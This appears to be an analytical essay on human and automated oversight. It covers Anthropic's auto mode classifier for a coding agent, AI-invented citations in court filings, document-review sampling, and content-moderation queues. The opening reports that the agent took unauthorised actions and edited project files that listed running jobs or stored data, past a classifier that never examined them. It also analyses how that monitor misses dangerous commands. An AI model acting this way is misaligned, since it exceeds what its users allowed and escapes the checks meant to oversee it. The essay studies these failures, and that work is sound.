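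The more lasting finding is that auto mode routes some consequential actions past its classifier. Of the 115 unauthorised actions that got through, 51 were edits to files inside the project, which the classifier never examined. Some of these files listed running jobs or stored data, and the agent edited them directly when it couldn't find the usual command. Auto mode treats project edits as low-consequence because people can undo them, but that is a poor assumption when another system acts on the file.

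The default rules also change. In March, auto mode blocked pushes straight to the main copy of a project's code. By November it allowed them, as long as the content didn't break another rule. A team that relied on that block would need to notice the change and add its own rule.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence for changing the default is an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

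Testers stopped 143 of the planted commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped six that auto mode allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
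| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also shows that requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone. Testers stopped 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were least useful where a second check was most needed.

The testers may have been less careful than they would be at work because none of their own code was at risk. Approving a deletion in a throwaway project is less reckless than it looks. But people who know that someone is evaluating them may take more care than usual. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the results are weak evidence of how people review commands whose danger is harder to spot.

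Anthropic was testing its own product and doesn't report how many different commands it used. If it used only a dozen, one that the classifier always misjudged could account for most of the misses, and another dozen might give quite a different rate. The developer Simon Willison, who has no stake in the product, found it believable that auto mode is safer than constant approval requests, but pointed out that it would still have let 11% of the commands through.

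These weaknesses cast more doubt on the size of the gap than on its direction. Even if developers stopped such commands three times as often in their own projects, they would stop about 41% of them, less than half of auto mode's rate. But the experiment doesn't show how auto mode compares with someone who reads every command. In March, Anthropic said that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for such people.

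### Whether the testers tired

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. Turan simulated a similar decline, although these testers started below the 20% that Turan's reviewer reaches when exhausted.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the command appeared. If it didn't, the two groups may have differed from the start. For example, if the command appeared after a set number of minutes, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would tend to be the fastest clickers, who would probably have missed more dangerous commands at any point.

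Even a randomised experiment of this kind couldn't separate tiredness from expectation. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester had seen dozens of harmless commands and no dangerous ones. People tend to miss things they rarely see (the low-prevalence effect), so the catch rate could have been lower even if nobody was tired.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model rated the harm of the actions in each session from 0 to 10.

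| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully reversible and confined to the user's workspace | Overwriting a scratch file |
| 7 | Serious harm to a live system | Deleting rows from a production database |
| 10 | Irreversible harm to the whole company | Leaking all of its source code |

A second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that scored 7 or more and that the user hadn't explicitly requested. In auto mode, 2.4% did.

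But the percentages depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose 63 of 10,000 sessions in each mode include a seriously harmful action. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63, the rate is 6.3%. If they flag 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all 63, perhaps because blocked commands look suspicious, the rate is 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally harmful. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode or what share of all sessions they were.

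The users differed too. Auto mode wasn't yet the default, so its users had chosen it, and they may have had different skills or given the agent different work. All of them had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, which companies with sensitive systems may be less likely to do.

Under "manual approval", a person may not have seen the harmful command either, because some of those users had probably written rules that let almost anything run. Auto mode sets such broad rules aside, so part of its advantage could come from that and not from better judgement about each command.

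### From approving to interrupting

People can also supervise an agent by watching it and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), published before auto mode existed, compared users with different amounts of experience.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which they approved all actions automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
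| Turns in which they interrupted the agent | 5% | About 9% |

A turn is the work an agent does between receiving a user's message and next stopping. Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users stop checking each step and instead watch for trouble. That is plausible, but other explanations are possible. Someone who approves each step has less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and the people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the tool enough to keep using it.

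People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%), which doesn't suggest that they were mainly preventing harm. Interrupting helps keep work on course, but it can come too late to stop an irreversible action. Anthropic later warned that this kind of supervision requires attentive, technically skilled users and becomes harder when several agents work at once.

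The agent can also pause on its own to ask for clarification. In the same research, Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic called such pauses an important kind of oversight, but auto mode discourages them to some extent by encouraging the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions.

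### What is left for people to review

Auto mode checks some actions more heavily than others, but the heaviest check it ordinarily uses is review by another model. When it blocks an action, the action normally goes back to the agent, whereas at Meta a code change that fails RADAR's checks goes to a human reviewer. For individual commands, auto mode mostly replaces human attention.

The fallback brings a person back, but it counts blocks regardless of how serious they are. At the 0.4% rate of false blocks, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach twenty blocks. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, so many of the prompts the fallback restores will be for harmless actions. A dangerous action that the classifier wrongly allows doesn't trigger the fallback.

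Anthropic said in March that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes changes to production systems, and it still recommends that people review those changes themselves. Users can follow this advice by writing rules that always require a prompt before certain commands, such as those that release software to customers. With such rules, auto mode becomes a form of graded review in which a person sees the most consequential actions, but users have to decide in advance which actions those are.

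The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that many developers won't sort the risks well. The freedom they gave their agents varied far more between developers than between kinds of work. The 65 who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm were no more careful about approvals. For six of seven types of action, they reported approving without close review more often than other developers. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on permissions, which seems better than leaving each person to sort the risks alone.

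If a coding agent prompted only for the most serious actions, prompts could be rare. In February, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents took were irreversible. The estimate relies on a model's judgement and covers many kinds of agent, but at that rate, prompting only for irreversible actions would mean eight prompts per 1,000 actions. Limiting what the agent can reach also reduces prompts. Anthropic cut them by 84% by running commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks network access by default and allows changes only inside the project. Like Nolla's short list of acne treatments, a sandbox limits the harm from an error that nobody catches.

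But showing fewer prompts might not be enough. The testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so a prompt probably also needs to show what a command will change. In the survey, developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve several risky types of action without a close look, perhaps because they were used to having something concrete to check. Anthropic could test both ideas by repeating its experiment with a group that sees only a few high-stakes prompts, each previewing the affected files or systems, with the dangerous command placed at random among them.

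## Legal filings and document review

Users of a coding agent have to guess which of its commands could do serious damage. Lawyers can often judge the stakes more easily, because a mistake in a court filing can mislead a judge, while one in a private list of ideas may go no further. Filings and document review also need very different checks. A filing might cite 30 cases, and a lawyer can look up every one. A lawsuit might involve a million documents, far more than anyone can afford to read closely, so courts let software sort them while people check samples.

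### How an invented citation reaches a judge

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. A language model can write a citation in the correct format for a decision that doesn't exist, and the citation will reach the judge if nobody looks it up first.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit over a knee injury on a flight. The passenger's lawyer was not admitted to practise in federal court, so when the case moved there, a colleague became the attorney of record. The first lawyer kept writing the briefs, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The colleague's name was therefore on filings for which he had not done the research.

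That research came from ChatGPT, and it included at least six decisions that did not exist. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of such incidents, records that when the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the decisions, the passenger's lawyers submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also made up. It also records that in June 2023 the judge, P. Kevin Castel, fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the fake cases. But Castel (2023) wrote in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper.

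The lawyers in *Mata* had little experience of ChatGPT's faults, but the lawyer who signed the brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a 2026 Delaware case, chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. He used an AI search tool to help draft and condense his arguments, and the brief he filed on January 22 contained invented quotations and legal principles. The other side pointed them out five days later.

In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the judge, Will (2026), describes a corrected brief that mostly just removed the quotation marks from the original. It still cited a 2002 decision for the idea that company fiduciaries nearly always have a financial stake in the company's success. That decision concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and doesn't contain this idea.

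Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that a law firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and that more than 200 employees had completed training on AI ethics. A lawyer there gave the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal, then filed the brief without reading the cited cases himself. In November the court fined him $2,500 but spared the firm because of its policy and training.

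The case also shows how easily a firm could assign AI output to the wrong review tier. The edited text went to a court, and a shortened sentence can misstate a case as badly as a new one. Yet a firm might put this task in a low tier because condensing a lawyer's own argument sounds like light editing. Basing the level of review on where the text will end up would be safer than basing it on what the lawyer asked the AI to do.

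Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm, had a similar failure in April 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026) reproduces the firm's apology to a bankruptcy court. Before using generative AI, the firm's lawyers had to complete two training modules, where they were told to "trust nothing and verify everything". Nobody followed the firm's AI policy for this filing. A separate citation review also missed the AI's inventions, along with errors that people had apparently made. Stricter AI rules wouldn't have caught the human errors, but a better citation check could have caught both kinds.

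In all three cases, the other side's lawyers flagged the problem. Opposing lawyers are good reviewers because they work independently and want to find mistakes. Colleagues may be less independent. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026), a senior lawyer in New York asked a local colleague to sign and file a memorandum that a junior lawyer had prepared with AI. Neither of the two more senior lawyers read the cited cases, so the extra names on the document did not mean extra review.

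Opponents don't catch every error either. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes one court that urged lawyers to report each other's citation errors because it feared undetected ones could lead to a wrong ruling. In another case, the court itself discovered that about half of the decisions cited in a brief either didn't exist or were attributed to the wrong court.

### What the number of cases can't measure

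Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has recorded 2,334 court cases involving hallucinated material, according to the November 23 article *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). His database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged.

The numbers have fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. A little more than halfway through the fourth quarter, the count was 117. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem.

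The fall may partly reflect the months that cases can take to enter the database. It held 1,455 cases on May 17 and had grown by 879 by late November. Judging by the quarterly figures, only about 700 of those date from after mid-May. The rest were presumably older cases that Charlotin found late, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably rise in the same way.

Even a complete list would include only errors that somebody noticed and a court discussed. It would leave out fake citations that opponents missed or lawyers quietly withdrew. Nor can an error rate be calculated from such a list, since nobody knows how many filings used AI. Brinsa describes a Stanford study that looked for AI-assisted text in 127,518 civil complaints, which could help estimate that number. But detecting AI writing doesn't show whether the law in it is correct.

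The remaining errors may also be harder to find. Anyone can search for a case's name and discover that it doesn't exist, but only someone who read the decision could see that the claim in *Leiske* was false. If AI tools now invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, the count could fall faster than the harm.

Comparisons between countries are no more reliable. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, a news report from June 2026, attributes 1,116 of the 1,600 cases then in the database to the United States, but Charlotin told Robert that US court information is easier to obtain. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that journalists searching published judgments found at least 25 cases with AI problems in 2026. The barrister Matthew Lee announced in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that his tracker for the whole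 UK, which includes suspected cases, had reached 100 by October.

The count also gives every case the same weight. In one of the English cases, a barrister relied on an invented ruling in a $21 million dispute between two oil companies. Another entry might involve a minor motion that would have failed anyway. A fine doesn't measure the harm either. The *Leiske* plaintiffs won their dispute despite the brief, so its false claims may not have changed the result, though they took up the court's and the other side's time.

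### Disclosing AI use or checking every filing

Some judges have responded with rules that apply only when someone uses AI. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of their filings or that a person had checked whatever it drafted. In 2025 the Delaware Court of Chancery issued a narrower order, *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI*, which applies to one man who was representing himself and had cited false authorities. According to Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks such orders, the certification must identify the AI-written sections and confirm that a person has reviewed the filing, including its citations.

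Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its legal arguments or that there is a serious case for changing the law. The duty is the same whether the text came from AI, a junior lawyer or an old brief. Delaware has its own version of the rule, and Will, a judge there, held that lawyers can't meet this duty by relying on a paralegal, let alone an AI program.

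The main objection to disclosure is that it flags harmless uses of AI and adds no checking. A lawyer who used AI to fix commas has to report it, while one who copied a wrong citation from an old brief does not. Disclosure will also become less informative as AI use spreads, and stricter rules for AI-written code have the same problem. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

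The argument for disclosure is stronger for people without lawyers. They account for most of the cases in Charlotin's database, as Hicks notes, and many may not know that a chatbot can invent a court decision. A form with instructions to look up every case could prevent some honest mistakes. Disclosure might also help a judge when the other side has no lawyer to check the citations.

But the useful part of such a form is the instruction to check, which a court can give to everyone. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". That seems better than asking about AI, because it specifies what to check and covers human errors too. It won't stop someone from signing without checking, as the *Leiske* lawyer did. There seems to be no good comparison of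 false citations in courts with and without either kind of rule.

Disclosure makes more sense for evidence, because a judge can look up a court decision but not whether a witness really used the words in a statement. Bot Mutiny describes an English case in which a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for a statement that would achieve the highest sentence and make a judge weep. A citation check would find nothing wrong with such a statement. The court needs to know how the officer produced it, because its value depends on it being the mother's own account.

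### How much checking a tool and task require

The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest professional body for US lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512 as its first ethics opinion on generative AI. According to LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024), lawyers should give AI output an "appropriate degree" of independent verification, which depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers may need to check less when they use a tool built for legal work or do a limited task such as generating ideas, particularly if past experience gives them good reason to rely on the tool. The Bar Examiner's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* infers that document review needs more checking than brainstorming.

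Mississippi's bar adopted the same wording in its Opinion 267. An article in the National Law Review argues that both bodies are wrong to suggest that some tools and tasks need less verification.

The objection is stronger when the level of review depends on the tool than when it depends on the task. A bad idea in a brainstorming session does little harm if a lawyer researches it before using it, so lighter review makes sense there. But a tool's reputation is only a guide to how likely an error is, and a fake citation does the same harm whichever tool produced it. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools. Today's tools are probably better, but those rates show why a specialised label isn't enough to justify lighter review.

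A short record with no errors can also be misleading, as in Utah's prescription pilots. If a tool gets 17% of its answers wrong, a lawyer who carefully checks ten of them has about a 16% chance of finding no errors.

Later court rulings leave little room for lighter checks on filings. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a March ruling against lawyers who blamed a clerk for filing the wrong draft. The court held that lawyers who file a document must read the cases they cite and review their subordinates' work. The ruling doesn't necessarily conflict with Opinion 512, since a court filing is the kind of task that should get the most checking. Firms could still review internal work more lightly, provided someone checks it fully before any of it goes into a filing.

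Full checking is also practical here. Software can compare a brief's citations with court records and flag those that don't exist, and the Free Law Project, which published Hicks's article, offers free tools for this. A lawyer must still read each case to check whether it supports the argument, but the software leaves more time for that.

### How well lawyers catch AI errors

There is little evidence on what share of AI errors lawyers catch. The court cases all involve errors that lawyers missed, so they can't show how many others were caught. The figures from Magesh and colleagues measure how often the tools go wrong before any lawyer checks the answers.

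The closest evidence comes from *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomised trial that Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues published in 2025. Law students completed six legal tasks with a specialised legal tool, with OpenAI's o1-preview model, or without AI. Both tools generally improved the quality of their work. The work done with o1-preview contained some hallucinations, while the work done with the legal tool contained about as many as the work done without AI.

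This somewhat supports the ABA's distinction between tools, although o1-preview is now very old. The researchers counted the errors left in the finished work, not the ones that students had removed, so the trial doesn't measure what share of errors the students caught. The participants were also students whose work would never reach a judge.

A firm that plants errors in practice briefs to measure how many its reviewers catch should test fake cases and misdescribed real ones separately. Reviewers who find every fake case may still miss a real one that doesn't support the argument.

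The catch rate has to be high because a brief contains many citations. Suppose an AI tool invents one citation in 100, independently of the others. A brief with 30 citations then has a 26% chance of containing at least one fake. A reviewer who catches 90% of fakes reduces that chance to about 3%. Checking only a sample would be much worse. If a brief contained one fake, a lawyer who looked up ten of the 30 citations at random would have a two-in-three chance of missing it.

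### Sorting a million documents

Sampling is more useful in document review. In a US civil lawsuit, each side must usually hand over the relevant documents that the other side requests, a process called discovery. A large company may have to search millions of emails, most of which have nothing to do with the dispute.

Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits discovery to what is proportional to the needs of the case. Judges consider the importance of the issues, the amount at stake, each side's resources and access to information, how much the documents would help, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. If reviewers read 50 documents an hour and cost $60 an hour, reading a million documents would take 20,000 hours and cost $1.2 million, which would be far out of proportion to a $500,000 dispute.

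Technology-assisted review reduces the work of reviewing documents. Lawyers first mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software learns from those decisions to rank the rest. Reviewers then read the highest-ranked documents, and in many systems the software updates its ranking as they go. They stop when they are finding few relevant documents and set the rest aside. Newer systems may instead use a language model to judge each document against written instructions, but people still have to decide where to stop and whether the result is good enough.

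Courts accepted computer-assisted document review long before ChatGPT. In 2012 Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved it in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a discrimination case with about three million emails. Rule 11 doesn't apply to discovery, but Rule 26 similarly requires a lawyer to make a reasonable inquiry before signing discovery papers. A reasonable inquiry into a million documents doesn't require reading each one.

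Human review also doesn't guarantee that a party finds every relevant document. In 2011, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack used data from a research competition to compare manual review with technology-assisted review. Manual reviewers were supposed to look at every document, but on average they found only about 59% of the relevant ones. Technology-assisted review found about 77% on average, and people looked at only about 2% of the collection. The technology-assisted results came from two of the most successful teams, one of which included Cormack, so a typical law firm might not do as well.

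### Testing the discarded pile

Lawyers can check how software sorted documents with an elusion test. They read a random sample of the documents the software marked as not relevant and count the relevant ones it missed. This audit sample works the same way whatever software did the sorting.

Suppose a company has set aside 900,000 documents, and its lawyers read 1,500 of them at random without finding a relevant one. If a share *p* of the pile were relevant, the chance of this result would be:

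(1 − *p*)^1,500

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is about 0.2%. Dividing three by the sample size gives a quick approximation. In the whole pile, that is 1,800 documents. The company can therefore be 95% confident that it has missed no more than about 1,800 relevant documents, but it can't conclude that it has missed none.

The upper bound rises quickly if the sample does contain relevant documents.

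| Relevant documents in the sample of 1,500 | Best estimate of the number missed | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,800 |
| 1 | 600 | 2,800 |
| 3 | 1,800 | 4,600 |

Whether 1,800 missed documents is a lot depends on how many relevant documents the review found. If it found 20,000, it found at least 92% of them. If it found only 600, it may have found as little as 25%. A poor search can therefore have a low elusion rate when relevant documents are rare, so lawyers should report both figures.

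The bound is also higher if reviewers overlook relevant documents in the sample. If they catch only half, finding none is compatible with as many as 3,600 missed documents instead of 1,800. Lawyers can plant known relevant documents in the sample to test how many the reviewers catch, as long as they leave those out of the count.

The sample must also come from the final pile. If the lawyers find a problem and have the software sort everything again with new instructions, they need a new sample to test the result.

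### When one document could decide the case

An elusion test counts every relevant document equally. Most of the 1,800 might be routine emails that repeat what the other side already knows, but one could be an engineer's warning that a car's brakes would fail. A sample of 1,500 from 900,000 documents has a one-in-600 chance of including that warning, and the lawyers would have to read 855,000 to raise the chance to 95%.

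The software may be less likely to miss an important document than a routine one. A clear warning about brakes probably contains the words the software searches for, and several people may have copies in their mailboxes. But an important document can also look unusual. A handwritten note, or an email in which colleagues avoid naming the problem, may not resemble anything the lawyers marked as relevant.

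A larger random sample is an expensive way to deal with this. Ten times as many documents would reduce the upper bound from 1,800 to about 180, but would still give only a one-in-60 chance of including the engineer's warning. It would make more sense to read all the brake designers' messages from the months before the first accident, whatever score the software gave them. Lawyers should keep the results of that search separate from the elusion test, so that the test's sample stays random.

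The company that does the sorting also has more reason to check documents it is about to release than those it has set aside. It suffers if it accidentally hands over confidential advice from its own lawyers, but it may benefit if it misses the engineer's warning, because the harm falls on the other side. A court can order that accidental disclosure doesn't give up the legal protection for such advice, but the other side will still know what it has read.

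Courts can partly correct this imbalance by letting the other side help design the test. In *Da Silva Moore*, the company agreed to show its opponents the documents it used to train the software, except for confidential legal advice. Because the opponents had the strongest reason to look for a document that would hurt the company, they could also choose some of the mailboxes that people read in full.

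## Content moderation queues

A social media company has much less time to deal with a harmful post than lawyers have to sort documents for a lawsuit, which can take months, because most of the post's viewers see it soon after it goes up. The company also has far more to sort. Lykouris and Weng (2024) report in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* that Facebook had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023. If the reviewers each worked 160 hours a month and divided all the posts between them, they would have about a seventh of a second per post.

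Software therefore makes most of the decisions. It usually estimates how likely a post is to break the rules, then removes posts that score above a high threshold, leaves up those below a lower one, and sends the rest to people. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes the same division, in which software may remove a post when it rates a violation as nearly certain and ranks less certain cases for reviewers.

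### How a post gets its place in the queue

A post can enter the human review queue when a user reports it or software flags it. Software then routes it to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*. Meta ranks queued posts by how severe the harm could be, how quickly people are sharing them, and how likely they are to break the rules.

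A simple way to combine the factors is to multiply them:

priority = probability of a violation × severity × expected further views

This is a form of expected loss, with reach measured in views. The table applies it to three posts, using invented numbers.

| Post | Probability of a violation | Severity | Expected further views | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline insult that is spreading fast | 40% | 1 | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |
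| Clear insult in a small group | 95% | 1 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Threat to kill a named person | 90% | 1,000 | 10 | 9,000 |

Although the borderline insult probably doesn't break the rules, it ranks far above the clear one. This makes sense because removing the clear insult would protect at most ten people. Only future views count toward the ranking, so a post that a million people have already seen would drop down the queue once it stopped spreading.

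The formula ranks the threat below the borderline insult because few people will see the threat, but its main danger is to the person it names, and that danger doesn't depend on views. Lykouris and Weng describe a 2022 paper from Meta that deals with this by adding a constant to the predicted views before multiplying by severity. A constant of 1,000 raises the threat's priority to 909,000 and barely changes the borderline insult's, which becomes 400,400.

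Review time matters too. In *QUEST*, Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021) describe a simulator that Facebook built to test changes to its queues. They measure the value of a review by the bad experiences it prevents relative to the effort it takes. A reviewer who needs ten minutes for a video could check 60 text posts at ten seconds each, so reviewing the video has to prevent far more bad experiences than reviewing one post to justify the time.

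The ranking also depends on whether scores from different classifiers are comparable. Suppose posts that score 0.8 for nudity break the rules 80% of the time, but posts that score 0.8 for harassment do so only 40% of the time. The harassment posts would get twice the priority they should. *Top K Ranking for Multi-Armed Bandit with Noisy Evaluations* (2021) argues for calibrating each classifier for this reason, which means adjusting its scores to match how often posts with those scores break the rules, before combining the scores.

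A well-calibrated model can still send the wrong posts to human reviewers. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as moderators and found that a standard correction improved calibration for every model without changing any model's decisions. Human review helped more when a model was least confident about the posts it got wrong. Which model was best also depended on how much worse it was to miss a harmful post than to flag a harmless one.

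### When reach is uncertain and the queue is full

A post's reach is hardest to predict when the post is new, which is also when removing it would do the most good. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways platforms rank posts for review. The first uses only the probability of a violation. The second multiplies that probability by the post's recent views, and the third multiplies it by the post's predicted remaining views.

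They use an example like this one to show how all of these can waste reviewers' time. Each hour, one text post and one video arrive, both equally likely to break the rules, and a reviewer has time to check one post. The text post will get 2,000 views an hour for five hours. The video gets 3,000 views in its first hour. After that, half of all videos get no more views, and the other half get 6,000 an hour for four more hours.

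A new video has more current views than a new text post and more expected total views (15,000 against 10,000). Under both methods that count views, the reviewer would therefore check every video and leave every text post up unchecked, resulting in 10,000 views of unreviewed posts for each hour's arrivals. If the reviewer instead waited an hour to see whether a video became popular, checked it only if it did, and otherwise checked the new text post, that total would fall to 8,000.

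Gocmen and colleagues propose a method that gives less weight to a small chance that a post will reach an enormous audience. They tested it on real viewing records from YouTube with made-up probabilities of a violation. It reduced views of violating posts by at least 3.6% compared with existing methods, or matched their reduction with 11–20% fewer reviews. But the simulations treated every view of a violating post as equally harmful. Moderators can reasonably wait to see whether an insult spreads before reviewing it, but they shouldn't wait when the post is a death threat.

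Lykouris and Weng address the earlier decision of whether to queue a post for human review at all. Fixed thresholds don't adjust to reviewers' workload, so the queue can overflow during an election and run short on a quiet night. Their method sends a post to a person only if the expected harm of leaving the decision to software outweighs the delay to other posts. It estimates that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting, so whether a post gets human review might depend on the day.

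The average loss under this method provably grows at most with the square root of the time posts stay visible, whereas it can grow in direct proportion to that time if moderation relies on software alone or people alone. The proof assumes reviewers are always right.

Lykouris and Weng's model also shows a risk in sending reviewers only the posts that look doubtful or harmful. The software learns from reviewers' decisions, so if it wrongly classifies a certain kind of post as harmless, nobody reviews those posts or corrects the error. Lykouris and Weng reserve some reviews for posts where a reviewer's decision would most improve the software. A random audit sample would serve a similar purpose.

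### What Twitter removed

A platform can have a sensible ranking policy and still not act on it. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) studied tweets from a single day in September 2022, before Elon Musk bought Twitter. Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 of them, and the researchers checked five months later which were still online.

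About 80% of the hateful tweets that Tonneau and colleagues studied were still online when they checked. Violent hate was no more likely to disappear than other hate, and tweets that got more engagement were, if anything, less likely to. Twitter was much more likely to remove scams and adult content, so the problem was not a general inability to remove tweets. Tonneau and colleagues caution that, because hateful tweets are rare, they could have detected only a large difference between violent and other hate.

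Software was good at ranking tweets by how likely they were to be hateful, but it could not reliably decide which ones were. About half of the hateful tweets were in the 3.2% with the highest scores. Only 0.29% of all tweets were hateful, so a reviewer would find one in about 345 random tweets and one in about 22 from the top-scoring group. Reviewers of the top-scoring group should therefore find more hateful tweets per hour and, based on the evidence on rare targets, miss a smaller share of them.

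The researchers then simulated a queue that ranked tweets by predicted hatefulness and early engagement. With the number of moderators Twitter had reported, the queue prevented about a quarter of people's engagement with hate, averaged across six languages. A large reduction would have required roughly 1,000 moderators for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic, yet Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese were effectively unmoderated at the reported staffing levels. Good ranking within each language can't make up for missing moderators, because the post at the top of the Arabic queue still needs a reviewer who speaks Arabic.

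Preventing 80% of engagement with hate in English would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. Doing so in all eight languages studied would have cost about 7.9%. The researchers deliberately assumed a slow, expensive review process, so the true cost might be lower. But they also assumed in their simulation that moderators would act shortly after a tweet appeared, which is hard to do with a busy queue.

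### How much moderators can handle

Makhijani and colleagues simulated moving one queue of posts to a different office. The move raised the total work by only 3%, from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, when reviewers had 1,660 hours available, but the average wait rose from about 3 minutes to 22. When reviewers have almost no spare time, they can't catch up after a surge, so a platform that keeps every moderator busy saves money but leaves harmful posts up for longer.

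The work is also hard to speed up. *CST* (2026), a paper on helping moderators sort online discussions, gives the example of the reply "I agree", which might support a hateful remark or an objection to it. A moderator has to read the rest of the thread to know which. The paper also cites an estimate that Reddit's volunteer moderators together worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020.

There is less evidence on accuracy, and most of it combines the mistakes of people and software. Meta estimated in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that 10–20% of its removals in December 2024, excluding those against large spam attacks, may have been mistakes. At millions of removals a day, that would be hundreds of thousands of mistakes a day. The estimate doesn't show whether moderators make more mistakes when they have less time.

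Some mistakes come from rules that people interpret differently. Even the trained annotators in the Twitter study agreed only moderately on what counted as hate, although they agreed more on extreme cases. Meta sends some posts to several reviewers and follows the majority, and it assigns more reviewers to posts that have more views or could do more harm. If each reviewer were right 85% of the time and made mistakes independently, a majority of three would be right 94% of the time. The gain would be smaller if all three misread an ambiguous rule in the same way.

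### Cross-check and whose harm counts

Moderators can also do harm by removing a post that breaks no rules, such as a journalist's report from a war zone. Since 2013, Meta has used a programme called cross-check to prevent some of these mistakes. In September 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the programme shielded celebrities and politicians from the company's rules. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, published its findings on the programme in December 2022.

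When Meta finds that an ordinary user's post breaks the rules, it usually removes it straight away. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* explains that posts by users on special lists stayed up while more people looked at them. There could be up to five reviews:

1. Software or a moderator finds a violation.
2. A regional team checks the post.
3. A specialist team checks it and may make exceptions to the rules.
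4. That team consults legal, policy and communications staff.
5. Senior executives decide.

Any reviewer who found no violation could end the process and leave the post up, but only the third and later reviews could lead to removal. The extra reviews therefore made Meta less likely to remove harmful posts as well as harmless ones. For example, if the second and third reviewers each made the wrong decision 10% of the time, independently, they would remove only 1% of the harmless posts that reached them but leave up 19% of the harmful ones.

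A final decision took more than five days on average, but about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. Meta told the Board that a post gets most of its views soon after it goes up, so even a correct removal often came after most of the damage. When the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of someone without their consent, the images stayed up for more than a day, which Meta blamed on a backlog, and got 56 million views.

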